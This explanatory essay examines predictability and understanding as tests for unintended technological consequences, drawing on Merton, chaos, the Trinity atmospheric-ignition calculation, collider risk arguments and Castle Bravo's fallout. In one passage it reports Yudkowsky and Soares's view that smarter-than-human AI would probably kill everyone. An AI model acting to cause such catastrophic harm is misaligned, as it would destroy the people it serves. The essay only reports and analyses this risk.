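# Predictability and understanding as tests for the unintended consequences of technology

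## What it means to intend, foresee, predict and understand

An unintended consequence of a technology is an effect that the people who made or used it did not aim at. People who judge new technologies, including AI, often use two criteria to guess how bad such effects might be. One is predictability, or whether the makers can state in advance what the technology will do. The other is understanding, or whether they can explain why it behaves that way. A technology seems safe if it meets both criteria and risky if it meets neither. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "predictability" and "understanding" mean, and people ordinarily use both words loosely.

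"Unintended consequences" is the loosest of these terms because it combines four questions about an effect, which are whether anyone aimed at it, whether anyone expected it, whether anyone could have predicted it from what people knew at the time, and whether anyone can explain it. Andrews's *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (2024) gives the example of a painkiller that makes patients drowsy. The doctor does not aim at the drowsiness, but she expects it and tells the patient not to drive. If the drug has been through trials, she can also say roughly how often drowsiness happens, even if she has no idea what the drug does in the brain.

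### Merton's five sources

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton opened the modern discussion in 1936 with his article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He wanted to know why people who act for a purpose, above all organisations that write their purposes down, so often cause things they did not foresee. He did not assume that unforeseen consequences are always bad. He wrote that the consequences of an action are, strictly speaking, only those things that would not have happened without it, but that in practice they result from the action and the situation together. He gave five reasons why foresight fails, and there are technological examples of each.

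- Ignorance: in the late 1890s experimenters tested X-ray tubes by holding their own hands in the beam, since nobody yet knew that the rays could cause cancer.
- Error, including the assumption that what worked before will work again: engineers reused guidance software from the Ariane 4 rocket in the faster Ariane 5, and in 1996 the new rocket broke up within a minute of its first launch.
- Immediate interest, which crowds out thought about anything further off: makers of cheap internet cameras hurried them to market with factory-set passwords, and in 2016 criminals took over huge numbers of such devices to attack websites.
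- Basic values, when people feel bound to do a thing whatever follows: founders who hold free speech sacred open a forum without moderators, and harassers drive the other speakers out.
- Self-defeating prediction, when a public forecast changes what people do: a navigation app reports that a side road is clear, and so many drivers take it that it jams.

Better science would remove the ignorance and some of the error. It would do little to help a manufacturer who never looks past the launch date, and the navigation app fails even though its information was good a few minutes earlier. So even in Merton's original list, only some of the causes come from a lack of knowledge about the device.

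### Expected but not wanted

Frank de Zwart, a policy analyst, traced in 2015 how "unintended" replaced Merton's word, "unanticipated", and put much of the blame on Merton himself. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, his best-known book, Merton later explained customs by the functions they serve, including "latent" functions that the participants neither intend nor recognise. He needed the word "unintended" for this, and he began to use the two words as synonyms. Other writers copied him. By the early 1960s "unintended consequences" had become the more common phrase in print, and de Zwart's Google Scholar search returned about 110,000 results for it and about 15,100 for "unanticipated consequences".

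The choice between "unintended" and "unanticipated" matters because the words differ in meaning. An effect nobody anticipated is always unintended, but people can anticipate an effect without intending it. Treating the words as synonyms leaves no name for such effects, which de Zwart calls "permitted outcomes". One of his examples is China's one-child policy, under which many families made sure of having a son. By 2010 the country recorded 118 newborn boys for every 100 girls. The research de Zwart cites indicates that officials foresaw the shortage of girls, went ahead with the policy, and kept the subject out of public debate. Yet scholars often describe the shortage as an unintended consequence, as if it had surprised the government.

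De Zwart thinks the confusion persists because it suits both analysts, who can claim to reveal something, and policy-makers, who can blame bad luck. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, apply the argument to technology. They combine several conversations they had had into one between a feminist scholar and an enthusiast for "smart cities" who wants a central control room to clear the traffic for ambulances. She raises mass surveillance, the danger of one hacked system disabling a whole city, and the fact that the patient will still have to wait once the ambulance reaches the hospital. "Sure," he replies. "There are always unintended consequences." That ends the discussion. She has just listed the consequences, so he cannot claim that they are unforeseeable, but calling them unintended lets him treat them in advance as bad luck.

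Parvin and Pollock's scene illustrates this but does not show how often it happens. De Zwart likewise grants that one has to establish foresight case by case. That takes evidence from before the event, such as letters, minutes or published warnings, because nearly everything looks foreseeable afterwards. Such warnings exist for leaded petrol.

With this in view, the terms can have fixed meanings:

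- An intended consequence is an effect that the people acting aimed at, either as an end or as a means.
- An unintended consequence is an effect they did not aim at, whether or not they saw it coming.
- An anticipated consequence is one that somebody in a position to act expected beforehand. It may be unintended all the same.

People intend a harm when it is their means to an end, but not when they only expect it as a side effect. Moral philosophers often illustrate this with two bomber pilots who expect to kill the same number of civilians. One bombs a town to spread terror, so the deaths are his means, and he intends them. The other bombs a munitions factory and would be glad if the houses next to it were empty, so he expects the deaths without intending them. The doctrine of double effect forbids the first raid and permits the second under certain conditions, though some philosophers doubt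 that the difference matters so much morally. Either way, the second pilot cannot say that he did not know. *Digital complicity*, which adapts Merton's essay to the makers of digital technology, reaches a similar conclusion about them, that people can be complicit in a harm without being its principal authors.

De Zwart also holds that nobody can intend a consequence without anticipating it, which is slightly too simple. A chemist who screens ten thousand compounds for a cure hopes each one will work but doesn't expect any particular one to. She has anticipated success only as a possibility. Many technological harms were anticipated in the same way, by somebody who thought of them and judged them unlikely. When we ask whether anyone expected a consequence, we therefore often also need to ask how likely they thought it was.

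### What counts as predictable

Predictability is how accurately someone can state a technology's behaviour or effects in advance, over a named range of conditions. The range matters because a bridge that is predictable under the loads and winds its engineers calculated for may be unpredictable in a wind they left out. A technology's tested range is the set of conditions under which people have actually tried it, and a good record inside that range is weak evidence of what will happen outside it. A claim of predictability also has to name the quantity being predicted. Casinos predict their yearly takings very well, even though they cannot predict a single spin of the roulette wheel.

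Feeling able to predict a system is different from being able to predict it. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), a study of how people experience automated systems, measures how far users feel they can tell what a system will do, and divides that feeling into effective, epistemic and aleatory predictability. The last two terms come from the theory of uncertainty, in which epistemic uncertainty is due to missing knowledge and shrinks as people learn more, while aleatory uncertainty is due to chance in the system itself and does not shrink. One participant expected a system to become more predictable with experience. That may well happen, but a user can also grow confident in a system because nothing unusual has happened yet.

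### What counts as understanding

Understanding involves how things connect, so it takes more than knowing a fact. A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window and know almost nothing else about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a mechanic who understands engines. She can make sense of an engine she has never seen before, and she can tell whether and how a change in one part will affect the others. For technology, then, understanding means grasping why a thing behaves as it does well enough to say what would happen if its parts or conditions changed.

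Catherine Elgin, a Harvard philosopher whose work helped bring the subject back into philosophy, gives a fuller account. On her first approximation, a person who understands a topic is committed to a broad, coherent body of information about it that is grounded in fact. The person would revise it if the evidence went against it, and can use it to draw nontrivial conclusions and perhaps to act. Not all of the information has to be true. Elgin argues in *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023) that understanding cannot consist only of true beliefs, because science gives people an understanding of its subjects through models that simplify and distort. The simplest model of a gas, for example, treats its molecules as points that do not attract one another. Real molecules do, but the model still explains quite well why the pressure in a tyre rises on a hot day. It fails for a gas that is about to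 turn liquid, so simplifications, too, are reliable only within the range where they have been tested.

Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, doubts that understanding a theory requires commitment to it, and adapts a well-known case about a creationist biology teacher. The teacher rejects evolution on religious grounds, but she reads the journals, runs advanced seminars on evolution and impresses her colleagues with her grasp of how the theory fits together. It would be strange to say that she does not understand it. This objection seems right for judging a technology, because an engineer's ability to work out what her machine will do under new conditions matters far more than whether she believes the theory. The definition above therefore leaves commitment out.

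Understanding, like predictability, can be illusory. Most people believe they know how pedalling drives a bicycle forward, but when psychologists ask them to explain it, many get it badly wrong. This matters in practice when one person builds a system and another has to approve it. Engineers in dangerous industries often write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing a good one used to be fairly good evidence that the engineers understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues fear that this is ceasing to be true, because teams work under time pressure and AI tools can produce documents that look coherent even when nobody understands the system. Drawing on Elgin, they propose testing whether the people who decide can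 reason about the system, explain it, make predictions from it, challenge the case for it and revise their view. They have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

A system is opaque when its makers or users cannot follow how it works even with full access to it. Opacity is therefore different from secrecy. A bank's credit formula may be secret but simple, while some AI models remain opaque even though anyone can download them and look at every number inside them. Interpretability is research that tries to reduce this opacity by explaining a trained AI model's behaviour from its internal computations.

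### A known rule with unpredictable results

Someone can understand a system without being able to predict it, as an example from school algebra shows. This is true even though Barrett and colleagues count prediction among the signs of understanding, and the mechanic can certainly predict things about her engines.

The rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*) takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and produces a new *x*, to which the rule is applied again. It has no hidden parts and involves no chance. Suppose the true starting value is 0.300001 and somebody measures it as 0.3, an error of one millionth.

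| Steps | Forecast, from 0.3 | Actual, from 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

For ten steps the forecast is excellent. By the twentieth it is worthless.

The rule amplifies errors because it doubles an angle. Any number between 0 and 1 is the square of the sine of some angle, so *x* can be written as sin²*θ*. Then 1 − *x* = cos²*θ*, and the rule turns *x* into 4 sin²*θ* cos²*θ*, which equals sin²(2*θ*). Any error in the angle also doubles, so the error in *x* roughly doubles at each step, on average over many steps. Twenty doublings multiply an error by 1,048,576, so an error of one millionth grows to about one, the width of the whole range. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely allows prediction for only ten more steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

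Mathematicians call this chaos, and someone who knows the rule still understands the system. She can explain why forecasts fail and roughly when. She can also predict what would happen if the rule had a 2 in place of the 4, which is that the values would settle down to one half from any start between 0 and 1. Her understanding even lets her predict that in the long run, for almost every start, a third of the values will lie below one quarter. But she cannot predict the thirtieth value from a start that she knows to only six decimal places. This uncertainty is entirely epistemic, since an exact start would give an exact answer, but nobody measures anything exactly.

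### Reliable results that nobody can explain

Prediction without understanding is common in medicine. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades with a fair idea of what a given dose will do, though nobody has settled how it works. Babylonian astronomers used an 18-year cycle they found in their records to forecast eclipses, without needing a theory of what an eclipse is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats the predictability of AI systems as a separate field of study from explainability and safety, though intertwined with both.

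Such a forecaster has no warning of when the pattern will fail. The records cover only past cases, so without knowing the reason for the pattern, the forecaster can only guess whether it will hold for a new patient, a higher dose or a combination with another drug. With an explanation, the forecaster can sometimes tell in advance, which is the best reason to want one even when the predictions are good.

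Occasionally one can limit the possible harm from a technology without being able to predict or understand how it will fail. A bounding argument shows that harm cannot exceed a limit even if every unknown takes its worst plausible value. A charged battery may fail in ways that no engineer can forecast or explain, but it cannot release more energy than it holds, including what its materials would give off if they burned. If that amount is harmless where the battery sits, the details of the failure do not matter much. The argument depends on how good the list of unknowns is, and it must rest on some well-understood fact, in this case the conservation of energy.

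### The device and what follows from it

All of this applies most easily to device behaviour, which is what the artefact itself does. The wider consequences are what follows in bodies, markets, societies or the environment once the artefact is in use. Somebody can understand the device behaviour completely without understanding these consequences. They could know everything about the petrol engine, for example, and learn nothing about suburbs from it. Merton had already seen that consequences come from the action together with the situation, and most of the situation is outside the machine.

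Andrews cites a hospital that installed a computerised system for doctors' orders to reduce medical errors. The death rate among patients rose afterwards, and the researchers who reported this attributed it to the system not performing in real use as people had anticipated. Software can pass its tests and still change how long a nurse spends at a screen, or who talks to whom in an emergency. Unlike valves, people also react to a technology and to forecasts about it, as the drivers did with the navigation app. Predictions about wider consequences are therefore usually less accurate than predictions about devices, and a claim that the makers "understand" a technology nearly always concerns the device alone.

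It is worth asking whether anyone could predict a device and whether anyone could explain it, and then asking the same about its wider consequences. The answers need a date, because people sometimes find the explanation years after the event. The two answers can combine in four ways, and each combination raises a different question about the case.

| Combination | Example | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
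| Predicted and understood | A bridge under its design load | What did the calculation leave out, and who would have noticed? |
| Predicted, not understood | Lithium | Where does the tested range end, and would anyone know on leaving it? |
| Understood, not predicted | The twentieth value of 4*x*(1 − *x*) | Can anyone forecast an average, or set a limit to the harm? |
| Neither | X-ray injuries in the 1890s | What reason did people have for going ahead? |

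## Could the first atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere? The calculation of 1942 to 1946

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to work out what an atomic bomb would do. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one, had barely begun, and the first test was three years away. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Edward Teller, one of the group, was already thinking about fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) traces his interest to 1941, when Enrico Fermi suggested that a fission explosion could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

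At Berkeley, Teller asked what the same explosion would do to air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they fuse. If each fusion heated the air around it enough to cause another, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan) prints a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, an authority on the nuclear reactions in stars, described what happened next. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, "got quite excited" and went to tell Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) adds that the two men discussed it at Compton's holiday home on a Michigan lake and decided that only further experiments could rule out the danger. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen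 nuclei could get close enough to fuse and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted this, but said that Compton never saw the calculation and went on worrying.

Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who had also been at Berkeley. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (report LA-602), by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is the written argument that people now cite. The government kept it secret until the 1970s. It is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, so it may not exactly match the argument that persuaded people before the test. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. But he was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, and had a motive to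 make his current conclusions look firm by comparison.

### Energy gained and energy lost

A nuclear reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore estimated both rates at a range of temperatures.

On the side of the gains, they judged that the reaction most to be feared was the one in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into a helium nucleus and a magnesium nucleus. It releases up to 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, the usual unit of energy for nuclear reactions). Oxygen nuclei are harder to break up and so less of a worry. How often nitrogen nuclei fuse depends on their cross-section, the effective target area that one presents to another, which physicists measure in barns. One barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. The energy each nucleus gains per second is proportional to

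*N* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × *Q*

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, *σ* is the cross-section, *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and *Q* is the energy released per fusion. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds found in a gas at that temperature.

The physics of the energy losses was fairly well known. Fast particles from the reaction share their energy with other nuclei, which pass some of it on to electrons. The hot electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the heated region.

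Nobody had measured the cross-section for reactions between nitrogen nuclei, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they lacked knowledge.

| What they did not know | What they assumed | Why it exaggerates the danger |
|---|---|---|
| How readily nitrogen nuclei fuse | A cross-section of 2 barns at every energy | This is about the full geometric size of the nuclei, as if electric repulsion never kept slow ones apart |
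| How much energy each fusion releases | 17.7 MeV every time | This is the value for the most energetic of the likely outcomes |
| Where that energy goes | All of it stays where the fusion happened | Fast particles would carry some of it away |

They also repeated the calculation with a more realistic cross-section, taken from George Gamow's theory of how nuclei occasionally tunnel through their mutual repulsion, and found far smaller gains at low temperatures. Then they considered other ways the reaction might keep going. An explosion over the sea would raise clouds of steam, which contains hydrogen, and the products of one fusion might react with fresh nitrogen. In the available measurements, the cross-sections for neutrons and helium nuclei striking nitrogen peaked at only around an eighth of a barn, so neither route could add much to a calculation that already assumed 2 barns.

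Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It falls as the air gets hotter, which they found disquieting, and reaches about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

The factor of 1.6 applies at a temperature to which no bomb could have heated the air. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at roughly a million degrees, because the explosion also has to heat the bomb's inert material, of which there is many times more than explosive. The worst case in the report is about 100,000 times hotter. Reaching it would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, the X-rays would gain more energy from collisions with hot electrons on their way out, which would increase the losses further.

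### What the bound left out

This is a bounding argument, and it holds as long as nitrogen nuclei fuse no more readily than the three physicists assumed. They concluded that the complexity of the argument and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable. They also allowed a distant possibility that air could burn in some less simple way than the one they had analysed. Choosing the worst value for every number in an equation protects against errors in those numbers, but not against a process that the equation leaves out. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through its shock and radioactive contamination.

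Bethe had a second argument that did not depend on the same equation. The nuclei abundant in air and water are also abundant in stars, whose centres are at about 20 million degrees. If any of them reacted violently at that temperature, the stars would have used them up or would produce much more energy than they do. Carbon in the sun takes several million years to react with hydrogen, which is at least 10¹⁴ times slower than an explosion. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers calculate the temperatures inside stars from theory.

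In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make the missing measurements of how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse, according to Wiescher and Langanke. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who took the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why they mattered. The nuclei fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

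In 1975 the question came up again, and the Livermore weapons laboratory recalculated the answer on a computer. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported that his staff had simulated a 375-megaton bomb, with more than seven times the yield of the largest ever exploded, and had assumed a cross-section for fast nitrogen nuclei five times their geometric size. The reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. Batzel also argued more simply that if all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused, the energy would heat that air only to about 17 million degrees once matter and radiation had reached a balance, with over 99 per cent of the energy in the radiation. This temperature limit does not depend on the fusion rate, but it does require the balance to set in faster than the nitrogen burns, which Batzel said his laboratory's calculations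 showed.

So the 1946 answer was right by a wide margin, but the nuclear tests changed the atmosphere in a way the report did not consider. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had looked at neutrons only to see whether they could help the air burn. Neutrons from a fission explosion also turn nitrogen into radiocarbon, a long-lived radioactive form of carbon that cosmic rays produce naturally in small amounts. Wiescher and Langanke write that the tests had doubled its concentration in the atmosphere by the 1960s. Plants took it up, and some of it is now in people's bodies.

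### "Three in a million"

The popular claim that physicists calculated a chance of about three in a million that Trinity would destroy the world comes from a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had proved to be more than approximately three in a million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", Buck wrote, and the work went on. The number has changed in retellings. Horgan's article gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

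After Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Both accounts are recollections. Buck's feature appeared seventeen years after the talk by the lake, and Bethe was not at the lake. The 1946 report supports Bethe's account, because it compares rates of energy and contains no odds from which anybody could have derived three in a million. If Compton gave the figure at all, it makes more sense as the largest risk he was willing to take. Bethe had been less categorical soon after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". He told Horgan that he never thought of ignition at Trinity and feared only that the bomb's initiator, which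 he had helped to design, would fail. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire, because the flash lasted longer than he expected.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

"Simply impossible" is a strong claim to rest on a calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. Someone who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is right. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

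P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(*X* | *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Bethe's "impossible" amounts to setting P(*X* | *A*) to zero, which would barely lower the total because nearly all of it comes from the second term.

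The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would have to be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, though they admit that physics may well do better. They sort the possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a flaw in theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats rocks. The yield error in the 1954 Castle Bravo test came from a flaw in the model. Flaws in calculation include unit conversion mistakes and programming bugs. The 1946 report ends with a doubt about its model, because air might burn in some less simple way than the report assumed.

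Conservative assumptions are therefore not enough, as Ord and colleagues say. It helps to have a second argument that could still hold if the first failed. The ignition question eventually had several, including arguments from the energy balance, the stars and the accelerator measurements.

They also answer some objections. An unknown flaw could mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, but when the calculated risk is almost zero, the true risk can't be much lower. Their reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil just because nobody can prove that it is safe. There is no plausible way that dropping it could cause a disaster, and not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. Their own argument might be wrong, but even someone who thinks that 90 per cent likely should raise a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

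### The collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator 27 kilometres round at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Before it started up in 2008, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Johnson, a legal critic of CERN's handling of the risk, shows how the reassurances changed in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams calculated that the Large Hadron Collider might, if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group answered that any black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, an effect that no experiment had confirmed and that a well-known theorist questioned in 2004. CERN then commissioned new work, which led to a long paper in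 2008 by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano.

Ord and colleagues think well of that paper because it offers three lines of defence. Several theories imply that small black holes decay quickly. If they did not, cosmic rays would already be making them in the earth. Only electrically neutral ones could pass through harmlessly, but black holes that don't decay should be unable to shed their charge. If they could shed it, any able to destroy the earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

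An earlier safety argument based on cosmic rays had contained an error. The safety case for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, rested partly on an analysis that put the risk from "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves, below two in a billion a year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to limit. The actual error was to count the earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have been alive to observe anything else. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, and found an even lower limit, below one in a trillion a year.

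For the Geneva collider, Ord and colleagues asked how small the risk from a flawed argument would need to be. Destroying the earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, that risk, the second term of the equation, must stay below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in ten million. If only one safety argument in 10,000 as good as this one has a serious error, the chance of disaster given such an error must be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no basis for assuming it was that low, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the existing report.

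The weak point is the 0.15 per cent, because the verdict of Ord and colleagues depends on the value of P(*X* | not *A*), and they concede that nobody has much idea what it should be. A flaw in the safety argument would not by itself make the collider dangerous. The collider could destroy the earth only if space had extra dimensions of the right kind and the black holes were stable and grew fast. A physicist could reasonably put the chance of all that well below 0.15 per cent, even without the safety report. But she would have to defend her number, and CERN preferred not to discuss numbers. Its chief scientific officer said that officials had instructions to call the probability zero. He compared the danger with the chance, allowed by quantum mechanics, that a pen will fall through a table. Johnson replies that the critics were pointing to a specific mechanism in published physics, not relying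 on that sort of chance.

Johnson concedes that CERN had one good reason to avoid giving figures, since the public may mistake an upper bound for an estimate. A risk proved to be at most one in a billion may be far smaller, or zero. The safety factor of 1.6 is easy to misread in the same way. He criticizes CERN more harshly because all five members of the group that wrote its safety report came from its own theory division. He also points out that the collider itself might have been the way to test Hawking radiation. Physicists could, by contrast, measure the nitrogen reaction safely in an accelerator, a few nuclei at a time, although they did not do so until after Trinity.

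### Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses the term "Type-0" vulnerability for the sort of technology Teller feared, one with a hidden danger that devastates civilisation by accident when people use it for an ordinary purpose. The atomic bomb turned out not to be one, at least as far as the atmosphere is concerned. Teller thought of the danger three years before the test, and the physics needed to assess it was mostly in place. With another technology, the dangerous process might be one that nobody has thought of, and a bounding argument would then leave it out.

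## The Castle Bravo test: a bomb two and a half times stronger than predicted

The physicists who worried about igniting the air got the right answer. Nuclear weapons have since become a common example of a terrible technology whose makers at least know what it will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that smarter-than-human AI would probably kill everyone, use them this way in *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the science of nuclear weapons is "pretty well understood", and that engineers can calculate roughly a weapon's power before building it and know exactly what concentration of fissile material will set off the chain reaction. They think nobody is close to understanding AI that well.

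This is one of ten differences between nuclear weapons and AI that Yudkowsky and Soares list, and most of the others have nothing to do with prediction. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than people, don't copy or improve themselves, and make no plans of their own. They are hard to build, and no venture-backed companies are increasing the world's stockpile tenfold every year. Most realistic nuclear wars would leave survivors to rebuild, and world leaders work to avoid nuclear war because they agree it would be a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that AI could be easier in one respect, because people who really knew what they were doing could choose much about how an AI thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives its own list of ten differences, such as that AI is general-purpose and that private companies lead its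 development, but none is about predicting what the technology will do.

The claim about calculation is still worth checking against the record. The worst entry is Castle Bravo, an American test.

### The morning of 1 March 1954

In November 1952 the United States tested Ivy Mike, a thermonuclear device, in which a fission explosion sets off a much larger fusion explosion. Mike weighed 36 tonnes, needed refrigeration and filled a three-storey building. Bravo used a new kind of fuel, and its designers hoped it would lead to a weapon that an aircraft could carry. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed Bravo, gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The device exploded on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands and yielded 15 megatons, more than any other American nuclear explosion.

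Within five hours of the test, radioactive debris was falling on the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, nearly 180 kilometres away, and it later reached Utirik, about 500 kilometres away. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the authorities evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen, but did not evacuate Rongelap and Utirik until two days after the test. The fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, which was outside the official danger area and had no warning. Later research put the exposure of its 23 crew at 290 roentgens, compared with a limit of 3.9 for the American atomic energy agency's own staff. One of the crew died that September, though Wellerstein's *Castle Bravo at 60* (2014) notes that people still dispute whether the radiation or the treatment killed him.

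### The yield and the fallout

In *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue that the mistake that let fallout reach the islands was separate from the mistake of underestimating the bomb's strength. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the agency, so neither was disinterested, but they draw mostly on documents from the time.

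Kunkle and Ristvet found that the yield was not a complete surprise. The scientists running the test had asked the designers for an upper limit as well as a best estimate, and eleven days before the explosion a telegram put the upper limit at about 15 megatons, a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The rule was to protect equipment against the most probable yield and people against the largest possible one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already told the planners in December to position aircraft for his own limit, which was higher than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

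Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that a bomb of the expected size would have contaminated the same atolls, because the height and shape of a mushroom cloud depend only weakly on the yield. Their evidence is Castle Union, a 7-megaton test that April, whose cloud rose to 29 kilometres and was 72 kilometres wide within ten minutes. This supports their point about the cloud's shape, but is weaker evidence of how much fallout a smaller bomb would have dropped. By their figures, Union gave Rongelap only about a fiftieth of the radiation dose that Bravo did. The two tests are hard to compare, because the Union bomb was on a barge in deep water and lifted far less coral. Kunkle and Ristvet accept that Bravo's extra yield made things worse.

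The failure that mattered most to the islanders was in the fallout forecast. The planners expected the top of the cloud to rise into the stratosphere, which begins at about 18 kilometres over the Marshall Islands, and stay there for a long time. Typical fallout particles sink about 1.5 kilometres an hour, so any that did come down would take more than 12 hours, and by then they would be thinly spread and much less radioactive. The Mike test seemed to confirm this, since the teams looking for its fallout could account for only about 5 per cent of the debris. Wellerstein's simpler explanation is that the wind carried most of Mike's fallout north over open sea, and the surveyors mapped only what went south.

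For Bravo, the planners therefore carefully calculated the fallout from the cloud's stem, which they assumed would be a column 24 kilometres wide reaching to the stratosphere.

| Quantity | Usual assumption | Assumption for Bravo |
|---|---|---|
| How long significant fallout lasts | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Smallest particles that count | 100 micrometres | 70 micrometres, which doubled the danger area |
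| Extra width allowed on each side | 10 degrees | 15 degrees |

None of this helped, because most of the fallout on the islands came from the head of the cloud, which was about 160 kilometres across. The explosion had carried up some ten million tons of pulverised coral, including grains half a millimetre wide that fell quickly. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had worried in 1946 about this kind of error, where the flaw is in the model rather than the numbers.

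Harold Plank, who directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, had raised this possibility before Bravo, reporting in July 1953 that some debris might have fallen from the part of the cloud in the stratosphere. The planners took care not to rely on the stratosphere to hold all the debris, and they refused a weather officer's request to relax the rules about wind direction. But they regarded fallout from that height as mainly academic.

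Mike had also made the planners less cautious about people. Before that test nobody knew what such a large explosion would do, so the authorities moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship for three days. Monitors found no fallout on Ujelang. Although this was only one test and the measurements were incomplete, it persuaded the planners that the earlier precautions were unrealistic. For the Castle tests, which had a smaller budget, the policy was to make every effort to avoid evacuations.

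At the end of March, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the wind had failed to follow the forecast. Wellerstein repeats the story that the wind changed, but Kunkle and Ristvet reject it. At the important heights, the winds were about 10 degrees off the forecast, in an unlucky direction but well within the normal error. Within about a week of the test, its scientists had traced the fallout to the top of the cloud.

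### The lithium explanation

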